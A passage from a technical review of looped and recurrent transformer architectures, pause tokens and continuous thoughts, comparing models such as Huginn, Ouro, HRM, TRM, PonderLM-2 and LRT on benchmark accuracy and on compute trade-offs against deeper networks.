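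Every pass makes its own prediction during training, and the loss for each token is

loss = Σₜ pₜ ℓₜ − β H(p)

where ℓₜ is the prediction loss after pass t and H(p) is the entropy of the stopping probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal. Without the entropy term, the gate would come to choose the last pass every time. Later passes usually predict better, so the gate gives them more weight, which gives them more training and makes them better still. In a second stage, Zhu and colleagues froze the rest of the model and trained the gate to continue only when another pass lowered the loss by more than about 0.005.

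On MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, the 1.4B model scored about 66% with this gate, using an average of 2.5 passes, and 67.4% when it always used four. Stopping once the hidden state had nearly settled, without a gate, came within one or two points of the gate's accuracy with similar compute.

Huginn has no gate either, so Geiping and colleagues stopped it when its predicted probabilities hardly changed from one pass to the next. Its score on a chat benchmark fell from 5.63 to 5.56. It used 3.5 more passes on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics. The number of passes therefore reflects how quickly a prediction settles, which may have little to do with how much calculation the question needs.

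### How accuracy changes with more passes

These are Huginn's scores in percent on three multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Passes | SciQ | WinoGrande | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.1 | 49.4 | 23.6 |
| 4 | 84.8 | 55.2 | 23.3 |
| 8 | 91.5 | 55.6 | 24.9 |
| 16 | 93.6 | 57.8 | 29.2 |
| 32 | 93.5 | 59.4 | 31.4 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |

Accuracy on SciQ, which mostly tests recall of scientific facts, levels off by 16 passes, while accuracy on MMLU is still rising at 32. On GSM8K, where the model writes out its reasoning, accuracy rises from zero with one pass to 34.8% with 32, or 42.1% under more lenient scoring. Accuracy levels off later when the prompt includes more solved examples. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it levels off after 8 to 12 passes with no examples, about 20 with one, and 32 with 25 to 50.

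Published results conflict on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings. Geiping and colleagues' table gives 45.1%, 48.7% and 65.2% for 8, 16 and 32 passes, while Le and colleagues, in their November 2026 review of looped transformers, give 58.5%, 64.7% and 65.2% for the same model. Geiping and colleagues also state that the model needs only eight passes to get near its peak on HellaSwag, so their table probably mixes two scoring methods.

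A version of Huginn with averaged weights scored 47.2% on GsM8K with 64 passes, under the lenient scoring. Under the distribution that Geiping and colleagues used, about one training step in twenty had more than 64 passes, so this score doesn't show that the model can make use of more passes than it was trained with. The averaging may also account for some of the gain.

Ouro gives a clearer test. The reasoning versions in this table write out long solutions before they answer. OlympiadBench contains math and science olympiad problems. All scores are percentages.

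| Passes | 1.4B, MMLU | 2.6B, MMLU | 1.4B reasoning, OlympiadBench | 2.6B reasoning, OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 51.6 | 2.2 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 67.6 | 59.7 | 68.6 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 73.6 | 70.7 | 75.6 |
| 4 | 67.5 | 74.6 | 71.6 | 76.4 |
| 5 | 66.6 | 74.4 | 72.3 | 71.9 |
| 6 | 65.8 | 73.8 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
| 7 | 65.3 | 72.9 | 69.0 | 57.6 |
| 8 | 64.5 | 72.2 | 66.8 | 39.3 |

Most of the gain comes from the second pass, and the fourth adds about a point. Beyond four passes, MMLU accuracy falls slowly, but the larger reasoning model loses almost half its accuracy on OlympiadBench by the eighth pass. Small errors may accumulate over a long written solution, which can't happen in a multiple-choice answer. The 1.4B model had trained on 3 trillion tokens with eight passes before the change to four, so the later training seems to have undone its ability to use eight. Zhu and colleagues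 report that the model's safety on a benchmark of harmful requests did keep improving past the fourth pass.

The model learned to spread its computation over four passes, so its very low scores after one pass don't show that a single pass is too shallow for these problems. An ordinary network of the same size, trained to answer after one pass, would learn to use its layers differently.

Extra passes can also help a model solve problems that need more reasoning steps than those it trained on. Le and colleagues describe an experiment by Kohli and colleagues, who trained a model with eight passes on problems that took up to 12 steps. With more than eight passes, the model solved some problems that needed more than 12 steps.

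Extra passes bring diminishing returns even when each model is trained with the number of passes it will use. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), Saunshi and colleagues ran a four-layer block between 1 and 12 times and found that accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the total number of layers applied. Going from 4 layers to 8 therefore adds about as much accuracy as going from 24 to 48.

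### Looped models in 2026

The strongest result on math problems combines loops with added positions. In *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) put blocks of learned tokens between the question and the answer and ran a 3-billion-parameter Llama model over them several times. In each pass, the model adds the hidden states from the previous pass to the tokens' embeddings. Their method, LOTUS, trains the final state at each added position to predict one token of a written solution.

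On GSM8K, LOTUS came within one point of written chain of thought. Coconut and similar methods had fallen further behind chain of thought as models grew beyond 1 billion parameters. LOTUS's thinking phase was 2.5 times as fast as chain of thought written in equations and 6.9 times as fast as chain of thought written in ordinary sentences. LOTUS uses a fixed number of passes, so a longer solution doesn't add sequential steps. Fan, Svete and Lee found that both the loop and the written targets were necessary. LOTUS therefore needs worked solutions for training, and its results can't show what a loop would learn from final answers alone.

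Reinforcement learning has also become more effective for looped models. Ouro's developers tried it after finetuning and got no significant improvement. RLTT, a 2026 method reported by Le and colleagues, rewards the predictions of every pass instead of only the last. It raised the accuracy of Ouro's 2.6B reasoning model on MATH-500 to 86.0%, compared with 71.6% for a standard method. Both trained versions had to finish within 2,048 tokens, so some of the difference could come from the RLTT version writing shorter solutions.

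### Puzzle solvers that refine an answer

Small looped networks attracted wide attention in 2025 through the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*. It has 27 million parameters and outputs a complete solution at once instead of writing it token by token. Two small transformers take turns updating two states:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x), run twice

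z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L), run once

Here x is the puzzle. Inspired by the brain, Wang and colleagues describe f_L as a fast module for details and f_H as a slow one for planning. The model runs this cycle twice and produces an answer. An outer loop then repeats the process up to 16 times, each time starting from the states the model has reached. Training corrects the model after every round of the outer loop, and a learned halting signal determines when to move on to another puzzle.

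Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, proposed a simpler explanation of the two states. One is the current answer, and the other is working memory for improving it. The Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, uses a single two-layer network for both:

z ← net(x, y, z), run six times

y ← net(y, z), run once

On a Sudoku puzzle, y holds a filled-in grid, and z holds the information the network uses to correct it. In each round of the outer loop, TRM runs three cycles of seven passes through its two-layer network. This applies 3 × 7 × 2 = 42 layers per round and 672 over 16 rounds.

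Both models were trained on about 1,000 examples per task, plus many altered copies of those examples for Sudoku and ARC-AGI. The Sudoku puzzles are extremely hard, and the mazes are 30 by 30 cells with a shortest route of more than 110 steps. Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, which the solver must apply to a new grid. The table gives accuracy in percent, with two attempts allowed per ARC-AGI puzzle.

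| Model | Parameters | Sudoku | Maze | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 27M | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| HRM | 27M | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM | 7M | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| TRM without attention | 5M to 19M | 87.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |

HRM was nearly perfect on Sudoku when trained on 3.8 million puzzles instead of 1,000. An ordinary transformer of the same size reached only 16.9% with that much data, so a lack of data doesn't explain its failure.

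HRM backpropagates through only the last two of its six steps, which assumes that its states have stopped changing by then, but Jolicoeur-Martineau found that they hadn't. Limiting TRM's gradient in the same way lowered its accuracy on Sudoku from 87.4% to 56.5%, and merging its two states into one lowered it to 71.9%. Among models trained with different numbers of passes, accuracy rose from 63.2% with 7 layers per round to 81.9% with 20 and 87.4% with 42, then fell to 84.2% with 72. A model with four distinct layers and fewer repetitions reached only 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks overfit the small training set, but doesn't have a theory to support this.

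### What produced the ARC-AGI scores

ARC Prize, which organises the ARC-AGI benchmarks, tested HRM's components one at a time in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). HRM scored 32% on the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on those of ARC-AGI-2, compared with 41% and 5% on the public sets. ARC Prize considered the ARC-AGI-1 drop somewhat larger than usual but not a sign of severe overfitting.

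HRM's hierarchy contributed little to its score. When ARC Prize replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else the same, the transformer scored within about five points of HRM. With one round of the outer loop, the two models scored the same. HRM also used more computation than the transformer, which could explain some of the gap.

The outer loop mattered far more. Allowing one refinement raised accuracy by 13 points, and eight rounds doubled it. But most of this benefit came from using the extra rounds in training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds but limited to one at test time scored over 15 points higher than a model limited to one round throughout. Additional rounds at test time had a smaller effect. Much of Coconut's gain on logic puzzles also came from its training procedure rather than from extra computation at test time.

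Altered copies of the puzzles, with rotated grids or swapped colours, were also essential. HRM used 1,000 copies per puzzle, but 300 gave nearly the same accuracy and 30 came within four points of the best result.

HRM's puzzle embeddings limit what we can conclude from its score. The model receives one input grid and an identifier for the puzzle, rather than all the puzzle's example pairs together. Training has to store the puzzle's rule in the identifier's embedding and the network's weights, so HRM can work only on puzzles whose examples were in its training data. When ARC Prize trained it on just the 400 evaluation puzzles' examples, leaving out 560 other tasks, it still scored 31%. Most of the score therefore comes from learning each test puzzle's rule during training rather than from skills that carry over from other puzzles. This is legitimate, since the hidden answers were never in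 the training data, but it makes the comparison with language models uneven. DeepSeek R1 scored 15.8% on ARC-AGI-1 without any training on the test puzzles' examples.

HRM's developers told ARC Prize that they had compared embeddings with giving the model the examples directly. Giving it the examples worked well on larger ARC-like datasets, but embeddings did much better on ARC's small dataset. ARC Prize did not repeat this comparison.

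TRM won first place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards, but it has the same limitation. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested a released version of TRM with four cycles. It scored 40.0% with the correct puzzle identifiers and 0% with blank or random ones. The 40.0% came from a majority vote over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, while a single attempt on the original puzzle scored 29.25%. ARC Prize had found that voting made little difference for HRM, perhaps because it mostly compared large pools of votes with somewhat smaller ones.

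Roye-Azar and colleagues also read out TRM's answer after each cycle. Accuracy was 38.3% after the first cycle and 40.5% after the fourth, and it did not change when they ran two more cycles than the four used in training. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that more rounds at test time hardly helped HRM on ARC-AGI, and they suggest that ARC puzzles need only a few transformations. On Sudoku, a model trained with up to eight rounds kept improving when it was given 16.

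Even on Sudoku, the rounds may not work like steps of reasoning. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025) gives examples of HRM solving difficult puzzles after only a few rounds, whereas a person would fill in the grid gradually. According to *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026), the remaining rounds do almost nothing once HRM has reached a plausible solution. Extra depth helps on these puzzles, but HRM may use it to find a whole solution that fits rather than deduce the cells one by one.

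### What a loop adds, and what it costs

For a 24-layer model with a 1,000-token prompt, running the layers four times takes as many layer evaluations as adding 3,000 filler dots. Looping raises the serial depth from 24 to 96 layers, while the dots leave it at 24 but add positions for intermediate results. A looped model with a fixed number of passes still has the limits of a fixed-depth transformer.

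Looping improves how well a model uses knowledge more than how much it can store. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments on invented biographies, small models stored about 2 bits per parameter with or without looping. On nested arithmetic with up to 24 operations, a three-layer model scored 11.0% with one pass through its layers and 92.2% with four.

A looped model repeats its layers for every token it generates, whereas a row of dots delays the answer only once. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), each pass must finish before the next begins, so in a standard implementation the time per token and the key-value cache both grow in proportion to the number of passes. Huginn generated 726 tokens per second with 8 passes, 380 with 16 and 201 with 32.

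Sharing the cache between passes saves much of the memory. When Ouro kept only the last pass's keys and values while generating text, its GSM8K score stayed nearly the same at 78.9%, while its MATH-500 score fell from 82.4% to 80.4%. When it kept only the first pass's keys and values, its GSM8K score fell to 18.7%. Each of the four passes still needed its own cache while the model processed the prompt. Limiting Huginn's cache to four passes did not lower its score on the chat benchmark.

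Training also takes more compute. *Closing the Loop* (2026) compares a four-pass, 1.4-billion-parameter model with ordinary models trained on the same data. The looped model needs about four times as much training compute per token as an ordinary model of its size. It needs 1.4 times as much as a 3.9-billion-parameter model that matches the looped model's inference compute at three passes, because training runs all four passes even if the looped model later stops at three.

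Le and colleagues conclude that training should depend on which passes will supply answers. If only the last pass will be used, the loss can apply to that pass alone. If the model should be able to stop early, earlier passes need training as well, but giving them too much weight lowers the last pass's accuracy. In one two-pass model, raising the weight on the first pass's loss from 0.01 to 0.05 increased accuracy from 42.1% to 46.0% after the first pass and from 52.4% to 52.6% after the second. Raising the weight to 0.30 increased first-pass accuracy to 48.5% but reduced second-pass accuracy to 52.2%.

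Stopping early may not save any time. In Ouro's released code, the gate only selects which pass's prediction to return, and the model still runs every pass. Even when a model does stop, part of the hardware can sit idle while other texts in the same batch finish their passes. Filling the empty places with tokens waiting to be processed made Ouro 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast in one test, but that test replayed recorded stopping decisions and left out the time needed to make them.

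Looping can add very little running time when loading the weights takes longer than using them. Le and colleagues cite a 125-million-parameter model on an iPhone 13 that ran each of its 30 layers twice in a row. Repeating the layers raised its running time from 15.6 to 16.0 milliseconds and its average accuracy on commonsense questions from 46.3% to 47.0%. A model with 60 separate layers took 29.0 milliseconds. The second run of a layer probably adds so little time because the phone has already loaded that layer's weights.

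## Extra steps compared with a deeper network at equal cost

Instead of giving a model extra steps, developers could use the same resources to add layers or train on more text. The better choice depends on which resource is scarce.

### What to hold equal

A comparison can match two models on any of these:

- Parameters, which determine how much storage a model needs.
- Layer evaluations per word at inference. A 16-layer model that runs its layers twice for each word performs as many as a 32-layer model that runs once.
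- Latency, the time that each word takes to appear.
- Training FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes.
- Unique training text, the number of tokens the model sees without repetition.

No experiment can match them all, and which model does better can depend on which ones are matched. In *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a 16-layer model that inserts one continuous thought after every word, so it performs 32 layer evaluations per word. The table compares it with ordinary transformers in bits per byte, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

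| What the two models share | With one thought | Ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Training text and (nearly) parameters | 0.783 | 0.818 (16 layers) |
| Training text and layer evaluations per word | 0.783 | 0.798 (32 layers) |
| Training FLOPs and layer evaluations per word | 0.783 | 0.769 (32 layers, twice the text) |

The model with thoughts does better than the 32-layer model in the first two comparisons. It does worse in the third because its training takes about twice as many FLOPs per token of text. These results favor the deeper network for a developer with plenty of text and limited compute, and the model with thoughts for one who is running out of text or needs a small model. The difference in latency is small. Compared with an ordinary 16-layer model, the model with thoughts takes 2.3 times as long per word and the 32-layer model takes 2.0 times as long.

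### The price of ten pauses in layers

Goyal and colleagues argued that pause tokens make better use of inference FLOPs than extra layers or attention heads would. For a standard transformer with l layers, hidden states of h numbers and a prompt of n tokens, their estimate of the cost simplifies to

FLOPs ≈ l × (12nh² + 2n²h)

When h is much larger than n, the second term hardly matters, and the computation is proportional to the number of positions times the number of layers. Adding p pauses then takes as much computation as adding p × l / n layers. With 24 layers and a 100-token prompt, ten pauses are equivalent to 10 × 24 / 100 = 2.4 layers. Two more layers would enlarge the 1-billion-parameter model by about 10%, and Goyal and colleagues doubt that this could raise the SQuAD score by 18 points, as pauses did.

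They are probably right about SQuAD, but they didn't train the deeper model. A gain that large also took 50 pauses, which by the same formula use as much computation as 12 extra layers. The pauses should therefore be compared with a 36-layer network, which is much harder to beat than a 26-layer one. On most of the other tasks, pauses gained about three points or less, which a few more layers might match. However, the formula doesn't count the computation that extra layers, like loops, repeat for every token of the answer.

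The argument about attention heads is weaker. Goyal and colleagues equate the compute for ten pauses with that for three more heads, which they say would add only 48 million parameters. But they assume heads 32 times as wide as the model's real ones and count the new weights in just one of the 24 layers. For heads of the real width, the compute formula gives about ten heads and 120 million parameters, roughly as many parameters as extra layers would add.

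### One continuous thought after every word

In *PonderLM-2*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) did train the deeper network for comparison. Their method inserts a Coconut-style continuous thought after every word, and the model learns to use these thoughts during pretraining on ordinary text. The model predicts the next word only after the thought has passed through all its layers.

Exact training has the same bottleneck as Coconut's, but with thousands of passes in sequence for a 2,048-token text. Zeng and colleagues instead start from rough guesses and improve all the thoughts at once, a technique called Jacobi iteration:

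1. Run the model on the text alone to get a first hidden state for every word.
2. Insert each hidden state after its word, run the model on this doubled sequence, and collect new hidden states from the inserted positions.
3. Do step 2 two or three times in all, then run the model once more and compute the loss at the inserted positions.

In a trained model, the change from one round to the next shrank by about two thirds each time, so a few rounds come close to the exact result. Training still takes about eight times as much compute as for an ordinary model. If the first pass takes 1 unit of compute, each pass over the doubled sequence takes 2, so K rounds and the final pass bring the total to 3 + 2K, or 8 with K averaging 2.5.

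Zeng and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter Llama-type models on 26 billion tokens, along with a version with twice as many layers. FLOPs are relative to the ordinary 24-layer model, and accuracy is averaged over nine tasks with no solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Inference FLOPs | Training FLOPs | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 24 layers | 1 | 1 | 9.04 | 47.7% |
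| One pause per word | 2 | about 2 | 8.58 | 48.5% |
| Two loops | 2 | about 2 | 8.35 | 49.8% |
| Ordinary, 48 layers | 2 | about 2 | 8.23 | 49.8% |
| PonderLM-2 | 2 | about 8 | 7.89 | 52.3% |
| Three pauses per word | 4 | about 4 | 8.17 | 51.0% |
| Four loops | 4 | about 4 | 8.04 | 50.9% |

Comparing the second and fourth rows is the closest thing to a direct test of Goyal and colleagues' argument. With equal text and about equal FLOPs in training and inference, the deeper network outperformed the one with pauses, though it had twice the parameters. The test doesn't cover their largest gain, which was on SQuAD, because SQuAD wasn't among the nine tasks and these pauses came before every word instead of after a question.

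PonderLM-2 beat the deeper, 48-layer network when both trained on the same amount of text and used the same inference FLOPs. With the same training FLOPs as PonderLM-2, that network could have trained on four times as much text, but Zeng and colleagues didn't run that comparison. They did compare a larger PonderLM-2 model with TinyLlama at equal training FLOPs. The PonderLM-2 model, with 1.4 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, averaged 58.5% on the nine tasks, while TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters and 3 trillion training tokens, averaged 55.4%.

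TinyLlama is a weak baseline because a model that small gains little from so much training text. Pythia-1.4B scored 54.1% after training on a tenth as much. Pythia-2.8B, trained on the same 300 billion tokens as PonderLM-2, scored 57.3% with about a quarter of PonderLM-2's training FLOPs. An ordinary model larger than Pythia-2.8B, trained with PonderLM-2's full compute budget, might well have scored higher than PonderLM-2.

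### Passing a hidden state to the next word

The Latent Recurrent Transformer, or LRT, gets serial depth more cheaply. An ordinary model has already computed a high-level hidden state for the previous word by the time it starts on the next one. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Recurrent Transformer*, pass this state to the lower layers at the next position. In this basic form, LRT adds no thought token and runs its layers once per word. The input to each layer becomes

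new input = α × old input + γ × m

where m is the previous word's hidden state, taken from layer 12 of 20 in one model, and training adjusts α and γ from starting values of 1 and 0.1. The model also mixes m into the keys and values that attention uses. Because each word builds on the state of the one before, the serial depth can grow with the length of the text.

In training, one pass over the whole text produces first estimates of all the states. The model then recomputes every other position, and then the positions in between, using the newest states each time. This takes about twice the FLOPs of ordinary training. On a small 8-layer model, this method gave three quarters of the improvement from exact word-by-word training, in three sequential stages instead of 256.

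These are the bits per byte for a 20-layer model with 1.3 billion parameters:

| LRT's training text (tokens per parameter) | LRT | Ordinary, same text | Ordinary, same training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.777 | 0.789 | 0.767 |
| 10 | 0.754 | 0.767 | 0.751 |
| 20 | 0.739 | 0.751 | 0.739 |
| 40 | 0.727 | 0.739 | 0.731 |
| 60 | 0.721 | 0.734 | 0.726 |

When trained on the same amount of text, LRT was ahead by 0.012 or 0.013 throughout. With equal training FLOPs, it was behind at the two smallest budgets, level at the third, and ahead by 0.004 or 0.005 at the two largest. A version with more parameters did slightly better but was also behind at the smallest budgets.

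LRT compares less favourably when measured by training time. In Huang and colleagues' implementation, an LRT training step took almost three times as long as an ordinary one, although it used only twice the FLOPs. In the time LRT needed to train on 40 tokens per parameter, the ordinary model could have trained on about 120, and with that much data it scored 0.726 against LRT's 0.727. LRT's clear advantage is its speed at inference. It took 9% longer per word than an ordinary model, while a model with two loops took 127% longer for about the same quality.

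### Depth compared with time

*Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers*, by the same group, adds the continuous thought described at the start of this section. For each word, the model:

1. processes the word, together with the final state from the previous word's thought;
2. feeds the resulting state back in and runs all the layers again;
3. predicts the next word from this second state, and passes the state on to the next word.

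PonderLM-2 has no direct connection like the one in step 3, so its next word can reach the thought only through attention.

The experiments used networks of 16 and 20 layers, with 0.8 and 1.3 billion parameters. Each layer has several feedforward networks and uses only some of them for any one token, a design called mixture of experts. The models in each column of scores trained on the same text.

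| Model | Layer evaluations per word | Parameters | Smaller size | Larger size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1× | 1× | 0.818 | 0.788 |
| Ordinary, double depth | 2× | 1.9× | 0.798 | 0.767 |
| Two loops | 2× | 1× | 0.804 | 0.774 |
| PonderLM-2 | 2× | 1× | 0.797 | 0.752 |
| LRT | 1× | 1.05× | 0.798 | 0.762 |
| LRT, double depth | 2× | 2× | 0.780 | 0.741 |
| LRT with one thought | 2× | 1.05× | 0.783 | 0.742 |
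| LRT, triple depth | 3× | 3× | 0.771 | 0.731 |
| LRT with two thoughts | 3× | 1.05× | 0.776 | 0.736 |

Huang and colleagues calculate how much of the gain from doubling LRT's depth a thought can recover:

recovery = (LRT − LRT with a thought) / (LRT − LRT with double depth)

At the smaller size, one thought recovers 83% of the gain from doubling the depth ((0.798 − 0.783) / (0.798 − 0.780) = 0.015 / 0.018). At the larger size, it recovers 95% (0.020 / 0.021). The model with one thought has about 48% fewer parameters than the double-depth LRT and almost the same latency. Two thoughts recover 82% and 84% of the gain from tripling the depth at the two sizes. Repeat runs of the same model differed by less than 0.001, so the double-depth LRT's lead of 0.003 at the smaller size is probably real. Its lead of 0.001 at the larger size is less certain.

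These percentages are for a single amount of training text. The next table gives results for the smaller size with increasing amounts of text, measured in tokens per parameter of the ordinary double-depth model.

| Text for the LRT models | LRT with one thought | Ordinary, double depth, same text | Ordinary, double depth, same training FLOPs | LRT, double depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.783 | 0.798 | 0.769 | 0.780 |
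| 20 | 0.755 | 0.769 | 0.746 | 0.752 |
| 40 | 0.733 | 0.746 | 0.730 | 0.729 |
| 60 | 0.724 | 0.735 | 0.721 | 0.719 |
| 80 | 0.718 | 0.730 | 0.717 | 0.712 |

At equal training FLOPs, the ordinary double-depth model's lead over the model with a thought shrinks from 0.014 to 0.001 as the training budget grows. The double-depth LRT's lead over the same model grows from 0.003 to 0.006, perhaps because its additional parameters become more useful with more training text. At the largest budget, the double-depth LRT also beats the ordinary double-depth model by 0.005. The recurrent connection therefore seems worth adding when there is enough training, but once a model has it, extra layers improve prediction more than an extra thought does.

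Two details make the narrow gap of 0.001 uncertain. First, the FLOP count omits the thought model's first pass over the text, which could add up to a quarter to its training compute. With up to a quarter more text, the ordinary model would improve by another 0.003 or 0.004, judging by its recent rate of progress. Second, Huang and colleagues say that no text repeats in these runs, but by their definition the ordinary model's longest run needs almost 250 billion tokens, and the corpus they name has about 100 billion. If the text did repeat, the ordinary model gained less from its extra training than it would have from fresh text.

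Huang and colleagues also retested PonderLM-2. At the larger size, it beat the ordinary double-depth model when both were trained on the same amount of text, as Zeng and colleagues had found. At the smaller size the two were level, and with 80 tokens per parameter PonderLM-2 was slightly behind, at 0.733 against 0.730. Huang and colleagues trained it with fewer refinement rounds than in the original recipe, which may have held it back. When they cut LRT's connection from each thought to the next word, its score worsened from 0.783 to 0.792, most of the way to PonderLM-2's 0.797. Much of a thought's benefit therefore depends on its direct connection to the next word.

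Predictions got worse when a model used more thoughts than it had trained with. A model trained with zero, one or two thoughts scored 0.789, 0.778 and 0.776 respectively when using those numbers of thoughts (lower is better), but 0.782 with three and 0.787 with four. A model trained with at most one thought scored 0.794 with none and 0.835 with four. Training with more thoughts didn't help much either. Separate models trained with exactly two, three and four thoughts all scored 0.779.

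### A pause that takes no position

Langford, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *Almost Free State Prediction Separation*, give the model extra computation without lengthening the sequence. They build on a hypothesis by Monea and colleagues that the hidden state at each position has to both summarise the text for later positions and predict the next word, and that these two roles compete. The model splits the roles between two streams that share all their weights. The state stream processes the text as usual. The prediction stream starts from the same learned embedding at every position, attends to the state stream's keys and values in each layer, and predicts the next word. It writes no keys or values of its own, so the cache doesn't grow.

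This free pause token adds no serial depth, because the two streams move up through the layers together. It also adds no computation on the prompt. During generation, the second stream almost doubles the FLOPs per token, but in a small test it increased the time per token by only about 1%, since memory speed often limits graphics chips and leaves some of their computing capacity unused. A server that handles many requests at once has less unused capacity, so the second stream could slow it down more.

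Langford and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with and without the pause. The pause lowered the loss from 2.8957 to 2.8673 nats (natural-logarithm units), which corresponds to 2.8% lower perplexity. Using the pause throughout training takes about 1.9 times the FLOPs, so they also tried adding it partway through. The last three columns give the difference from an ordinary model, where a minus sign means the pause did better.

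| Pause starts | Loss | Same text | Same training time | Same training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the beginning | 2.8673 | −0.028 | −0.005 | +0.006 |
| After 42.5% of training | 2.8691 | −0.027 | −0.012 | −0.005 |
| After 75% of training | 2.8756 | −0.020 | −0.013 | −0.009 |

The ordinary model's loss falls by about 0.037 each time its text doubles. With 1.9 times the text, it would reach a loss of about 2.861, which is 0.006 lower than that of the model that used the pause throughout. If the pause starts after 75% of training, training takes 0.75 + 0.25 × 1.9 = 1.225 times the ordinary model's FLOPs. With 22.5% more text, the ordinary model would reach about 2.885, so the late pause gives a loss 0.009 lower. The pause does better at equal time than at equal FLOPs because the second stream uses the hardware more efficiently.

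Adding the pause late in training works better because the model needs only about 15 billion tokens to learn to get most of the pause's benefit. The margins are small and come from one model size, with essentially one training run per version. The first row's comparison at equal FLOPs also relies on extrapolating the ordinary model's loss from 150 to 190 billion tokens. This test compared the pause with training on more text, so it doesn't show how the pause compares with a deeper network.

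A version that needs less compute has the two streams share one feedforward computation, which lengthens training by as little as 9%. With that 9% increase, its loss was 2.8966, compared with 2.9064 for an ordinary model trained with the same batch size. But the best ordinary model, which was trained with a different batch size in the main experiment, reached a slightly lower loss of 2.8957.

On CORE, an average over about twenty benchmark tasks, the full pause raised the score from 0.327 to 0.347. An ordinary model trained on 50% more text scored 0.348. The standard error is about 0.01, too large to rank the pause versions against each other.

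### When loss and reasoning disagree

Most of these comparisons measure how well a model predicts ordinary text, and a better score doesn't guarantee better reasoning. Looped models are the clearest example. In an experiment by Saunshi and colleagues that Le and colleagues review, every model performed 24 layer evaluations per word and trained on 250 billion tokens. A 12-layer model that ran its layers twice averaged 34.3% on mathematical word problems, compared with 29.3% for an ordinary 24-layer model, but its perplexity was worse, at 7.90 compared with 7.40.

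One explanation is that predicting text depends heavily on memorised facts. Zhu and colleagues found that looping doesn't increase the amount a model can store per parameter, and the looped model here has only half as many distinct layers to store facts in. This comparison isn't enough to confirm that explanation, because perplexity reflects factual recall along with everything else that helps predict a word.

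The advantage in mathematics also depended on how the 24 evaluations were divided:

| Distinct layers | Runs | Mathematics score compared with 24 distinct layers |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | +5.0 points |
| 8 | 3 | −0.9 |
| 6 | 4 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 6 | −4.5 |

The model with six distinct layers did better than the one with eight, which wouldn't have happened if sharing simply became more harmful as the number of distinct layers fell. This irregular order suggests that chance accounts for a point or more, and chance may also have contributed to the 5-point gain. All four looped models beat ordinary models with the same number of distinct layers, but they used more computation.

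In other studies that Le and colleagues reviewed, the results also differed with the budget. RINS, a 2025 method that repeats an early block of layers, reached a lower loss than an ordinary model at equal inference FLOPs once the compute budget was large enough. In 2026, Schwethelm and colleagues replaced distinct layers with shared ones that ran four times, and the loss rose. Repeating layers can therefore improve a model of a given size without matching a network that has distinct layers throughout.

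Mixture-of-Recursions, a 2025 method by Bae and colleagues, uses a learned router to select which tokens go through the shared layers again. With 20 billion training tokens, it reached a loss of 2.7749, compared with 2.7824 for an ordinary model, and used about 25% fewer FLOPs. A plain looped model that ran its layers twice had the highest loss of the three, 2.8079, but its average benchmark accuracy was slightly higher than the ordinary model's, by 0.3 points.

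The recurrent methods have had only limited tests on reasoning. After reinforcement learning on GSM8K, LRT solved 14% of the problems in one attempt, against 7% for an ordinary transformer, and 50% against 38% within 16 attempts. Zeng and colleagues continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 5 billion tokens, either in the ordinary way or with one thought per word. The thoughts raised GSM8K accuracy from 10.0% to 12.6% without written reasoning, and they helped more with it, raising accuracy from 24.3% to 32.9%. Both versions trained on the same text, but the one with thoughts used several times the training FLOPs and twice the inference FLOPs per token. Zeng and colleagues didn't test a deeper network on these problems.
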